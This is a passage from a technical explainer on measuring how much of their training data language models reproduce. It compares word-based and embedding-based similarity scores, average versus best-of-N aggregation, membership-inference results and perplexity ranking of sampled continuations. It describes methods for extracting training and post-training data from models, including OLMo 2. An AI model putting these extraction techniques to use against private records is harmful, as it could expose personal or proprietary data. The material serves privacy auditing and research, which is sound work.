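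Cre(c, s) = Σ (1 − Cov_L(c, s)), for L from A to B

With lengths from 2 to 4, the fox continuation gets an index of (1 − 7/9) + (1 − 3/9) + (1 − 0) = 1.89, and the dog continuation gets the maximum of 3. A high value means that the model reproduced little of the suffix, so Hallinan and colleagues reverse the sign. Since the number of lengths is fixed, the reversed index ranks continuations in the same order as their average coverage over those lengths.

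The table gives every result for the two continuations.

| Measure | Fox continuation | Dog continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Hamming distance | 2 | 6 |
| Levenshtein distance | 2 | 6 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Token-set overlap | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence | 7 of 9 words | 3 of 9 words |
| Longest common substring | 3 words | 1 word |
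| Coverage by runs of 3 or more words | 3 of 9 words | 0 |
| Creativity Index, lengths 2 to 4 (lower is closer) | 1.89 | 3 |

In their experiments, Hallinan and colleagues found that coverage and the Creativity Index nearly always separated members from non-members better than the longest common substring did. They suggest this is because coverage counts several matches instead of one and takes the length of the suffix into account. Both reasons fit the example.

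### Two names with two meanings

The abbreviation "LCS" has different meanings in different papers. Hallinan and colleagues use it for the longest common substring, counted in characters or words and not divided by length. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, use it for the longest common subsequence. In the fox example, the longest common substring is 3 words and the longest common subsequence is 7.

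The two papers also use "coverage" differently, although Yin and colleagues cite Hallinan and colleagues for theirs. Yin and colleagues collect the distinct n-grams of every length from three words up to the length of the longest common subsequence, and calculate the share of the suffix's n-grams that the continuation contains:

n-gram set coverage(c, s) = |𝒩(c) ∩ 𝒩(s)| / |𝒩(s)|

Here 𝒩 is the set of n-grams with those lengths. The longest common subsequence in the fox example has length 7, so the lengths run from 3 to 7, and the suffix has 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 25 such n-grams. The continuation contains one of them, "the red fox", so it scores 0.04, compared with 0.33 under the other kind of coverage. Yin and colleagues' version falls faster because each wrong word prevents a match for every n-gram that includes it, and most of the n-grams are long.

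The formula can also give a worse continuation a higher score. Suppose a continuation had only "the red fox" in common with the suffix. The longest common subsequence would be three words long, so only the seven three-word phrases would count, and the continuation would score 1/7, or 0.14. That is higher than the score of the fox continuation, which got four more words right. The effect matters less when a model reproduces long passages, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between low scores.

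### Dividing by the suffix or by the continuation

A raw count such as "7 words in common" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts are. Dividing it by the length of the true suffix gives recall, the share of the original that the model reproduced. Dividing by the length of the continuation gives precision, the share of the model's output that matches the original. The two are equal in the fox example because both texts have nine words.

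Precision and recall differ when the generated text and the true suffix have different lengths. If the model reproduced the whole suffix and then added nine unrelated words, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5. If it generated "the red fox" and stopped, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.33. Jaccard similarity falls in both cases because it divides by the combined vocabulary. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) instead divides the length of the longest common substring by the length of the shorter text. This gives the three-word fragment a perfect score, so a tester who uses this measure should also require a minimum length.

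Recall suits most extraction tests because they measure how much of the true text the model reproduces. Yin and colleagues use it as the reward when they train a model to reconstruct texts, since a model can't raise its recall by writing less. However, a longer continuation can score higher without any memorisation, because a thousand words will contain most of the common words in a short suffix and probably a few of its phrases.

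Yin and colleagues therefore add a length penalty to these rewards. In most of their experiments, a continuation keeps its full score if its length is between 67% and 150% of the suffix's. Outside that range, they multiply the score by the shorter length divided by the longer one. The penalty starts abruptly. With a nine-word suffix, a continuation of 13 words would keep its full score, one of 14 would lose more than a third of it, and one of 18 would lose half. Hallinan and colleagues more simply stop each continuation when it has as many tokens as the true suffix.

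The tester should also leave the prefix out of the comparison. If the prefix were half of the text, and the tester compared the prefix plus the continuation with the whole text, even a worthless continuation would have a recall of at least 0.5. Yin and colleagues calculate scores both ways but report reconstruction quality on the suffix alone. Even a suffix-only score can be somewhat inflated, because names and technical terms from the prefix often occur again in the suffix, and a model can get them right just by staying on the subject.

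### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Suppose the model had generated "a scarlet fox cleared a little rock wall". It shares only two words with the true suffix, "fox" and "wall", so every measure so far would give it a low score, although it describes much the same event. An embedding model can detect this kind of similarity. It turns a text into an embedding, also called a vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

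cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

BERTScore falls between comparing words and comparing whole texts. It makes a vector for each token in its context, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the cosine similarities of the pairs. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) orders ROUGE-L, BERTScore and whole-text embeddings on a scale from wording to meaning, with whole-text embeddings the loosest. The paper tested whether memorised text explained how accurately models labelled data, and found no sign of this with ROUGE-L. It used the other two measures to check whether ROUGE-L had simply been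 too strict to detect the memorisation. If so, they should have shown a stronger link, but the correlation was negative with all three.

### The case for embeddings

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest argument for embeddings in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They studied post-training data, the curated questions and answers that developers use to turn a model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. This data is expensive to collect and gives a developer a competitive advantage. A competitor would benefit almost as much from a reworded copy as from the original, so Barbero and colleagues argue that a measure of leakage should count reworded copies too.

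In their main experiment, Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its post-training data, including about 939,000 question-and-answer examples. They prompted the model with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, which were introduced in post-training, so there was no true suffix to compare with the output. Instead, they searched all the examples for the closest match to each output, first by string similarity for 100,000 outputs and then by embedding similarity, computed with Google's gemini-embedding-001, for a million.

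To measure string similarity, they used the normalised Levenshtein score and a variant, Indel similarity, which counts a substitution as two edits and divides by the combined length of the two texts. They counted an output as memorised if its string similarity was above 0.9, a threshold Google had used for Gemini 2.5. Almost no outputs met this threshold. Far more counted as memorised when they compared embeddings instead, with a threshold of 0.95. They estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

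In one of their examples, the model reproduced an arithmetic question, the correct answer and the working, but changed the four wrong options in the multiple-choice list. The embedding similarity to the training example was 0.986, but the Levenshtein similarity was only 0.699. In another, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word and gave the right answer. The training example also contained five options and a calculation, which lowered the string similarity to 0.43, while the embedding similarity was 0.97. String matching sometimes picked the wrong training example. For an output about using petrol to put out a fire, its best match was a question about an elephant on a cupboard, which had a similar layout. Longer outputs also consistently got lower Levenshtein scores.

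Most people would agree that the model had reproduced the loan question, so string similarity over a whole document can miss real copying. This is partly because of normalisation, though. Checking for a long common substring, or measuring recall of the question alone, would have detected the copied sentence without embeddings.

The factor of ten is less certain than the individual examples. Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by inspecting outputs at different scores, and a different threshold would give a different factor. They also count texts with an equivalent meaning as training data, so some of the difference comes from this broader definition.

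One of their examples, with an embedding similarity of 0.95, illustrates the difficulty. The model wrote a problem about a girl called Emily who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother, who grew 2. In the training example, Emily was 55 inches tall and had a sister instead of a brother. The name and the structure surely come from the training data. But a model trained on many such problems could also produce a new one by changing the details, which is roughly what developers hope it will learn to do. Barbero and colleagues' definition counts this as memorisation of a template, but it would not be the near-exact copy that Cooper and Grimmelmann require.

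Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the extracted data was useful for training. They trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering, and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. The results were similar on most of eight benchmarks, and better on a set of school maths problems (78% against 74%), but clearly worse on following instructions (50% against 66%). This is good evidence that the outputs have much of the original dataset's value for training. The test doesn't measure how many of them are copies, since well-made new questions would also be useful.

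Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, reproduced some of its training questions exactly, so identifying them did not require an embedding. Barbero and colleagues found the repetition surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and does not directly train a model to repeat the questions.

### Why unrelated texts can have high cosine scores

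A continuation can have an average embedding similarity above 0.8 to the true text while sharing little of its wording. In Yin and colleagues' tests on pre-training data, average cosine scores were between 0.82 and 0.84 even where the continuations contained only 1.5% to 7.6% of the suffixes' n-grams. The tested texts were in the training data, so some of the similarity could come from memorised content in different words. But the scores changed little when the amount of shared wording changed. For Llama 2 7B on book passages, replacing the true text with a paraphrase cut average n-gram coverage from 1.5% to 0.5%, while the average cosine fell only from 0.827 to 0.815.

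Even unrelated texts can have a high cosine, partly because many embedding models place their vectors in a narrow part of the space, a property known as anisotropy. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the cosine between unrelated texts would usually be close to 0, with a typical deviation of about 0.04 in 768 dimensions.

The cosine that indicates a close match depends on the embedding model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% for all-mpnet-base-v2, 82.6% for e5-base-v2 and 84.5% for gte-base. The average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 ranged from 0.189 to 0.763, depending on the model. A threshold such as Barbero and colleagues'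 0.95 therefore applies only to the embedding model for which they chose it.

Tacheny corrects this by fitting an increasing function that converts each model's cosines to the human scale. After this correction, the average gap between the scores and the human ratings was at most 0.04 for every model. The corrected scores depend on the instructions the raters followed, and they no longer matched the ratings in two datasets with different instructions. Someone auditing long documents would need ratings of long documents or a different kind of baseline.

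Cosine scores with a high floor can still be useful for ranking pairs. The six models ranked the pairs about equally well, and an increasing correction cannot change a ranking. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 embedding models. No alternative ranked pairs noticeably better than cosine for the ten models with well-spread vectors, which included most of the models trained specifically to compare texts. For the nine models with crowded vectors, the best alternative improved the correlation with human judgements by an average of 0.055. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so the floor by itself doesn't affect it. Neither study included the embedding models that Barbero and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used, so the exact floors of those models are unknown.

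The other part of the explanation is the prefix, which usually reveals the subject, style and main names of a text. Any competent continuation will therefore resemble the true suffix in meaning, whether or not the model has seen the text. Correcting the scale cannot fix this, because the similarity is real even though it isn't evidence of memorization.

The tester has to find out how high the score would be without memorisation. One check is to score each continuation against both the true suffix and the suffixes of other texts on the same subject. If the average cosine is 0.83 with the true suffix and 0.80 with the others, only the difference of 0.03 needs explaining. This check doesn't remove the advantage the model gets from the particular names and events in the prefix. A matched control deals with that better, because it also gives the model a real prefix.

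Barbero and colleagues' figures show why a baseline is needed. When they gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that begins any text, the average similarity to the closest post-training example was already 0.857. Adding the marker that opens a user's turn raised it to 0.892. The increase supports their claim that the chat markers bring out post-training data. But the baseline comes from a model that had already trained on those examples, so it doesn't show what similarity a model without that training would reach.

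### Matching the score to the claim

A claim that a model can reproduce a private detail requires an exact match on that detail. If a test allows five edits, a 50-token passage containing a phone number would pass with one digit wrong, but the number would be useless. A continuation can also fail the test despite containing the correct number, if the rest of the passage is garbled. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* includes a keyword test, which checks whether chosen words appear in both the continuation and the suffix. This suits names or diagnoses, but a model may output a common diagnosis without having memorized it.

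Near-verbatim matches, long common substrings and coverage by long runs can support claims that a model reproduces an author's wording. Short runs are much weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues report that capable models also generate short passages from matched texts outside their training data at very high rates. Cooper makes a related criticism of a study that used a coverage score called bmc@5 to measure how much of various books a model could reproduce. The study varied the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) but did not run the score on books that the model couldn't have memorised, so its coverage figures include an unknown number of false positives. Word-based scores need controls too, even though their floor is lower than that of embedding-based scores.

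Vocabulary overlap and shared subsequences are weak evidence about a single text, because ordinary language produces so much of both. They can still be useful for membership inference, which only requires members to score higher than comparable non-members on average.

Embedding scores can support claims about content, such as that a model has revealed the substance of a report or the question types in a proprietary dataset, but they can't establish that it copied the wording. Barbero and colleagues themselves regard exact or very close matching as the right standard for card numbers and copyrighted paragraphs. A continuation that closely matches the content can still get facts wrong. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model reconstructed a worked solution about powers of a matrix. It reproduced the key step, that the powers repeat in cycles of three, and correctly divided 2,009 terms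 into 669 full cycles with two left over. But it got the sums within each cycle wrong and answered 2,010 instead of 4,018.

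## Does the average or the best of N recover more?

The best of N scores can never be lower than their average, so best-of-N always appears to recover at least as much. The size of the gap depends on the number of continuations, how much their scores vary, and which similarity score is used. The average describes what a single request to the model typically produces, while the maximum describes the closest copy in a given number of requests.

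### Ways to combine the scores

Besides the average and the maximum, a tester can use the minimum or the median. The median is the middle of the N sorted scores, or the mean of the middle two if N is even.

Pooled recall works differently. It collects the n-grams of all N continuations and measures what share of the true suffix's n-grams appears anywhere in the collection:

pooled recall = |G(s) ∩ (G(c₁) ∪ … ∪ G(c_N))| / |G(s)|

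Here G(x) is the set of n-grams in text x. Of the eight two-word phrases in "the red fox jumped over the low stone wall", the earlier fox continuation and "a fox jumped over the low gate" each contain four. Only "over the" is in both sets of four, so together the continuations contain seven of the eight. Pooled recall is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for each continuation alone.

Pooled recall is therefore at least as high as the recall of the best single continuation. A high value can mean that the model has memorised a passage in pieces. But no user would see the assembled passage, and putting it together requires knowing which pieces to keep.

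The median doesn't change much until a model copies the text in about half of its continuations. The minimum requires even more frequent copying, because one poor continuation is enough to lower it. If each sample has a 90% chance of being a perfect copy, all 32 samples are perfect in only about 3% of runs.

### Two texts that change places

Suppose a tester samples 32 continuations for each of two texts. For text A, one continuation is a perfect copy and the other 31 score 0.1. For text B, every continuation scores 0.3.

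| Rule | Text A | Text B | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.13 | 0.30 | settles on the expected score |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.30 | settles on the typical score |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | falls or stays the same |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.30 | rises or stays the same |
| Pooled recall | 1.00 | 0.30 to 1.00 | rises or stays the same |

The last row assumes that the scores measure n-gram recall. B's pooled recall would be 0.3 if every continuation reproduced the same part of the suffix, but could reach 1 if the continuations reproduced different parts.

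Text B has a higher average than text A but a lower maximum. Someone who prompts the model once will usually get more of text B, but only text A ever appears in full. An auditor looking for complete copies would miss A by checking only averages, because A's average of 0.13 looks like ordinary overlap between unrelated texts.

The maximum is also unstable here. If A's perfect copy has a probability of 1/32 per sample, a new run of 32 samples will miss it with probability (31/32)³², or about 36%. In those runs A's maximum is 0.1, and A ranks below B on both the maximum and the average. A's average varies much less, from 0.10 with no perfect copy to 0.13 with one and 0.16 with two. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation is 0.43 for A's maximum and 0.03 for its average.

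### Why the maximum rises with N

Let q(t) be the chance that a single continuation scores at least t. The best of N continuations scores at least t unless all N fall short of it. For scores between 0 and 1, this gives

expected average-of-N = ∫₀¹ q(t) dt

expected best-of-N = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − q(t))ᴺ] dt

The second expression applies the formula for repeated attempts to every possible score, not only to exact matches. N does not appear in the first expression, so more samples make the average more precise without changing its expected value. A larger N raises the second expression whenever the scores vary. The two expressions are equal when N is 1.

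For text A, the expected best score is 0.1 + 0.9 × [1 − (31/32)ᴺ]:

| N | Expected average, text A | Expected best, text A | Average and best, text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

With fewer than eight samples, A's expected maximum is also lower than B's, so a best-of-N ranking can depend on N as well as on the texts.

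The best score rises with the number of samples even when the model has memorised nothing. Suppose the scores for an unseen text follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected best score is then about 0.29 for 16 samples, 0.30 for 32, 0.33 for 100 and 0.36 for 1,000. The increase slows but doesn't stop until the score reaches its upper limit.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this increase in a study of unlearning (removing the influence of chosen training texts from a model). In one test, they prompted versions of Llama 3.2 1B with questions about 20 of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a set of questions and answers. A response scored 1 if a separate model judged that it implied the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The prompts were questions, not prefixes, but the statistics are the same.

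The table gives the expected best score for different numbers of samples. The first column is also the average score.

| Model | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| After unlearning with LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |

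The retrained model's training data did not include the 20 authors, yet its expected best score over 128 attempts was 0.622. Many of the questions presumably have guessable answers, such as an author's genre. A question from another of their datasets asks which bus route number will replace 666 on the way to Hel in Poland. The answer, 669, is easy to guess because it is so close to 666, and a Llama 2 7B model retrained without the article gave it in at least one of 64 samples.

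Best-of-N figures are therefore comparable only at the same N. The model trained on all the authors had an expected best score of 0.527 with four samples, while the model retrained without that data reached 0.565 with 64. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that the retrained model had more information about the authors.

The two unlearning methods switch rank, as text A and text B do. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO on average and with up to 64 samples, but more with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that methods keep the same ranking across sample sizes in almost all their tests, so this reversal is an exception. It still matters when choosing between these two methods for a model that many people will query.

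More samples can help separate memorisation from guessing, but only up to a point. The difference between the first two models in the table grows from 0.119 with one sample to 0.283 with 32, then falls to 0.264 with 128. Eventually both models get most of the guessable answers right, which leaves little room for a difference.

Maricato similarly found that drawing more samples increased recovery of both members and non-members. A tester should therefore draw as many samples for each matched control as for the text under test. With fewer samples, the control would have a lower expected maximum even if neither text was in the training data.

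Papers often report maxima for different values of N. In their main experiments, Hallinan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations for each book excerpt and 50 for each text in the other datasets. Yin and colleagues sampled 32 in most experiments and 16 in the rest. The two groups' maxima would therefore differ even for the same model and texts.

### A steadier estimate of the maximum

A tester can reduce the instability of best-of-N by drawing more than N continuations. Reisizadeh and colleagues generate a larger batch of M scores, then calculate the average maximum over every possible subset of N. No computer has to list the subsets. If the sorted scores are s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍M₎, with s₍₀₎ = 0, the estimate is

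Σ (s₍ⱼ₎ − s₍ⱼ₋₁₎) × [1 − C(j−1, N) / C(M, N)], for j from 1 to M

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The bracket is the chance that a random subset of N scores contains at least one from the j-th upwards.

There are six ways to choose two of the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. One pair has a maximum of 0.1, two have a maximum of 0.2 and three have a maximum of 1.0. The estimate of best-of-2 is therefore (0.1 + 0.4 + 3)/6, or about 0.58.

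The maximum of a single batch of N is also correct on average, but Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that its variance is at least as high. They found that around 200 samples were enough for stable estimates. For text A, the expected value is 0.67, but a single batch of 32 gives either 0.1 or 1.0. An estimate of best-of-32 from 200 samples would fall between about 0.55 and 0.82 roughly three-quarters of the time.

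A larger batch also provides estimates for every smaller N, so the tester can plot the expected maximum against the number of attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise such a curve with two numbers, the expected score from one sample, L₁, and a rate γ:

expected best-of-N ≈ 1 − (1 − L₁) × N^(−γ)

A larger γ means leakage rises faster with repeated attempts. On TOFU, γ was 0.359 for the model trained on all the authors and 0.155 for the retrained one. For 128 samples, the formula gives 0.875 and 0.608, close to the measured 0.886 and 0.622.

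### How large the gap is in practice

Yin and colleagues report both the average and the best of 32 continuations for texts in the training data of several open models. They sampled the continuations for each text at temperature 1, with top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. The prefix was about half of the text for books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. For the other datasets, it was the whole problem or user request plus the first quarter of the answer. The table gives the results as percentages, with the best of 32 before the average.

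| Texts and model | Jaccard similarity | N-gram set coverage | Embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA book excerpts, Llama 2 7B | 19.9 / 15.6 | 4.9 / 1.5 | 89.6 / 82.7 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard, Qwen2 7B | 16.6 / 11.4 | 16.7 / 7.6 | 87.9 / 81.6 |
| Scientific papers, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15.7 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 2.4 | 87.6 / 83.4 |
| Olympia Math solutions, Tulu 2 7B | 22.4 / 15.5 | 11.7 / 5.0 | 92.2 / 87.3 |
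| AIME maths solutions, Tulu 2 7B | 19.9 / 12.9 | 14.7 / 5.7 | 91.8 / 85.1 |
| Aya multilingual answers, Tulu 3 8B | 41.6 / 26.5 | 40.0 / 23.9 | 90.4 / 84.9 |
| WildChat conversations, Tulu 3 8B | 35.8 / 28.1 | 33.7 / 24.0 | 92.9 / 89.5 |

On BookMIA, the best continuation covers more than three times as many of the suffix's n-grams as the average one, though still under 5% of them. Taking the maximum makes the recovery look larger, but these excerpts still don't count as successful extractions.

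The gap between the average and the best of N depends on the measure because the floor and spread of the scores differ between measures. Most continuations contain few long phrases from the true suffix, so average coverage is low. A continuation that copies one passage matches many overlapping n-grams and can score far above the rest. Exact matching is the extreme case because nearly every continuation scores 0 and the occasional copy scores 1. Under this measure, if the suffix has a very small probability, the expected best of 32 continuations is almost 32 times the average.

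Jaccard similarity varies less in relative terms because almost every continuation contains common words and some of the topic's vocabulary. Its best scores are about 1.3 to 1.6 times the averages. Embedding cosines average above 80% for all these texts because the prefix fixes the subject, and the best continuation scores only 3 to 7 points higher.

The choice of continuation can still matter for embeddings. On BookMIA, the average cosine is 17.3 points short of a perfect score, and the best of 32 closes 6.9 of those points, or 40%. Average coverage is 98.5 points short, and the best of 32 closes only 3.4 of them. The gap between the best and average cosine looks negligible as a ratio but large as a share of the distance to a perfect score. It would be better to compare this gap with the one for matched controls, which would show how much of it arises without memorisation.

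When Yin and colleagues replaced the book excerpts with paraphrases, average coverage fell by two thirds, but the best of 32 fell only by about half, from 4.9% to 2.5%. A paraphrase may keep some of the original phrases, so the 2.5% may be higher than chance alone would produce. But it suggests that a sizeable part of the 4.9% could come from phrases the model would produce anyway.

Using the best of N instead of the average can also change which of two datasets ranks higher. The longest common subsequence averaged 42 for the Wikipedia texts and 35 for the scientific papers, but the best of 32 was 52 for Wikipedia and 59 for the papers. Because the models and text lengths differ, neither comparison shows which texts the models memorised better.

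The figures in one row may come from different continuations, because Yin and colleagues take the best score separately for each measure. The continuation with the most shared vocabulary may not have the longest copied passages. The figures are also averages over many texts, so a best coverage of 4.9% could mean that the model recovered about 5% of every excerpt, or all of one excerpt in twenty and none of the others.

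### Telling members from non-members

Membership inference needs a summary that differs between members and non-members, which may not be the most stable or the highest one. Hallinan and colleagues prefer the maximum because a model seldom reproduces a non-member closely. If the model copies a member in 2% of samples, 50 samples contain at least one copy about 64% of the time. The same copies raise the average by less than 0.02, which ordinary differences in how predictable the texts are can easily hide.

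The argument depends on how often the model reproduces non-members by chance. In Maricato's tests of Pythia 2.8B, a sample recovered at least half of the true suffix for 18% of members and 4% of non-members. For code from GitHub, the non-member figure was 11%. Close matches are more common for members, but they are common enough among non-members in code to cause many false positives.

Hallinan and colleagues used the maximum in all their experiments after it performed best on small validation sets, each 5% of the data. For a benchmark of 500 texts, that is only 25, too few to distinguish reliably between rules that perform similarly. Their appendix reports the choice but not the results for the average, median or minimum. With the maximum, sampling more continuations improved detection on BookMIA for every similarity measure they tried. They attribute this to a more accurate picture of the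 model's output distribution. A more accurate picture would help an average too, but the maximum also benefits because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare copy.

Maricato provides the missing comparison, testing three sizes of Pythia on MIMIR, a benchmark that takes members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split. The prefix and suffix were each 64 tokens long. The table gives the AUROC for each way of combining the scores.

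| Measure | How the samples are combined | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram recall | Pooled | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.614 |
| 5-gram recall | Average | 0.558 | 0.566 | 0.565 |
| 5-gram recall | Variance | 0.526 | 0.518 | 0.478 |
| Jaccard similarity | Maximum | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Jaccard similarity | Average | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.582 |
| Jaccard similarity | Variance | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.501 |
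| LCS | Maximum | 0.544 | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE-L | Average | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.565 |

Maricato argues that averaging hides a rare close copy among the other scores, while an extreme value preserves it. The 5-gram results fit this argument, with an advantage of 0.035 to 0.049 for the extreme statistic. But although Maricato groups that statistic with the maxima, it is pooled recall over all the samples, not the recall of the best one, so its advantage could come from combining fragments of several continuations.

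The maximum has no advantage for the other measures. For Jaccard similarity, it ties with the average on one model and is slightly worse on the other two. The maximum LCS is worse than the average ROUGE-L on all three, though the two may not define a common sequence in the same way. One likely reason is that unrelated continuations share more single words than five-word phrases, so the highest Jaccard score among many samples may reflect words that match by chance. A shared 5-gram is more often a sign of copying.

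Variance performs close to chance because it cannot distinguish an unseen text from a thoroughly memorised one. It is low both when the model never copies a text and when it always does.

All these differences are small. With about 1,000 texts split evenly between members and non-members, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Testing both rules on the same texts makes their comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.01 is still weak evidence. A classifier that never queried the model and used only the texts reached 0.646, higher than any result in the table, so the choice between the average and the maximum mattered less here than the differences in wording between members and non-members.

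### Rules beyond the average and the maximum

The average and the maximum each discard most of the information in the N continuations. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) used language model agents to search for better ways to turn the same continuations into a membership score. The agents proposed a formula, coded and tested it, and used the results to propose another, trying up to 100 designs for each model and dataset. The researchers then tested the best design on separate texts. Their baseline was the maximum coverage score of Hallinan and colleagues.

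For Pythia 1.4B on scientific papers in MIMIR, the AUROC rose from 0.547 with maximum coverage to 0.730 with the best new formula. The increase was smaller for GitHub code (0.664 to 0.750) and medical papers from PubMed (0.689 to 0.729). The best formulas for scientific and medical papers used edit distance, and the best one for code used rare n-grams. The formula found on scientific papers worked well on some other datasets but not on GitHub.

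These results suggest that maximum coverage leaves much information unused. The new formulas also changed the similarity score, so the results don't show that taking the maximum is the cause. The formulas could also use the tested text as well as the continuations, so some of the gain may come from differences between the member and non-member texts themselves.

Tran and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the n-gram scores of the individual continuations. It did not consistently beat well-designed fixed formulas even on the model and benchmark it was trained for, and it did much worse on others. A tester can also apply a fixed formula to a new model without first finding labelled members and non-members.

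*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes SimMIA, a method that makes the average more informative by changing what the tester samples. SimMIA gives the model the true text up to each position and samples only the next word, N times, so that one wrong word doesn't affect the rest of a continuation. It uses word embeddings to measure how similar each sampled word is to the true one, averages those similarities, and then combines the results across positions.

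The benefit is clearest for exact matches. A model that gives each of 50 true words a probability of 0.9 will rarely get all of them right in one continuation. Sampling one word at a time would still produce the correct word in about 90% of samples at every position. But the tester has to supply the true text throughout, so a high score does not mean the model could reproduce the passage from its opening.

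### Which figure answers which question

Average-of-N measures how much of a text the model typically reproduces in one attempt. It suits comparisons between models or decoding settings, including comparisons between studies that use different values of N. Also reporting the median can help when a few perfect copies might account for most of the average. For text A, an average of 0.13 and a median of 0.10 would be some evidence that a few continuations differ from the rest.

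Best-of-N measures how close the model comes to the text within N attempts. A single perfect copy proves that the model can output the text, however low the average is. A privacy audit usually needs the best-of-N figure, since one accurate copy of a private record can do harm even if the other 31 continuations are useless. N should reflect how many attempts the people considered in the audit could make, and sampling more than N continuations makes the estimate more reliable.

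For membership inference, the evidence does not favour one rule for every measure. A tester can choose the rule using a separate set of known members and non-members, then keep it fixed for the texts under test. Trying several rules on the same texts and reporting the best result would exaggerate the test's accuracy. Saving the individual scores takes little effort and lets other researchers calculate whichever summary they need.

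Best-of-N also depends on someone being able to identify the best continuation. An outsider without the true suffix cannot score the candidates, and if they pick one at random, their expected recovery is the average-of-N.

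## Can the right continuation be picked without the true text?

A high best-of-N score doesn't mean that someone without the true suffix could identify the correct continuation. If one of 32 continuations matches the true suffix exactly and the rest are fluent but wrong, the best-of-32 score is 1, but that person still has 32 plausible texts to choose from.

The outsider can still use other signals, such as how probable each continuation is under the model. With a useful signal, their recovery falls between average-of-N (a random pick) and best-of-N (a perfect one). In *ETHICIST*, Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023) measured how far short of best-of-N an outsider would fall. They sampled 100 continuations from GPT-Neo 1.3B for each of 1,000 prefixes from Google's extraction challenge. The true suffix was among the 100 for 69% of the prefixes, but their method ranked it first for 63%. The gap might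 be larger elsewhere, since the benchmark contains only passages that the model can reproduce exactly from some prefix.

### Generating and ranking candidates

In the generate-and-rank approach that Yu and colleagues describe, the outsider samples N candidate continuations and then ranks them. The ranking replaces the similarity score with one that depends only on the candidate, the prefix and the model. As *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* points out, this turns extraction into membership inference among the candidates.

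Ranking always puts one candidate first, even when every candidate is wrong. The outsider therefore also has to decide whether to believe the top candidate, by comparing its score with those of the top candidates for other prefixes or with a fixed threshold. A signal can be good for ranking candidates but poor for deciding whether to believe the top one, or the reverse.

**Perplexity** is the simplest signal. For a candidate with n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it is

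perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | prefix, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower is better and 1 is the minimum. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 16.2% has a perplexity of 1.04, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a perplexity of 1.15. For candidates of equal length, perplexity gives the same ranking as probability, which researchers usually call likelihood.

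Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity works in one of the two earlier examples. In the passage where Pythia 12B got one token wrong under greedy decoding, the true suffix was more probable than the greedy continuation, so an outsider with both candidates would choose correctly. In the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy continuation was slightly more probable, so the outsider would choose the wrong one, although it may be nearly the same text as the true suffix. Yu and colleagues found that the true suffix often did not have the lowest perplexity among 100 candidates.

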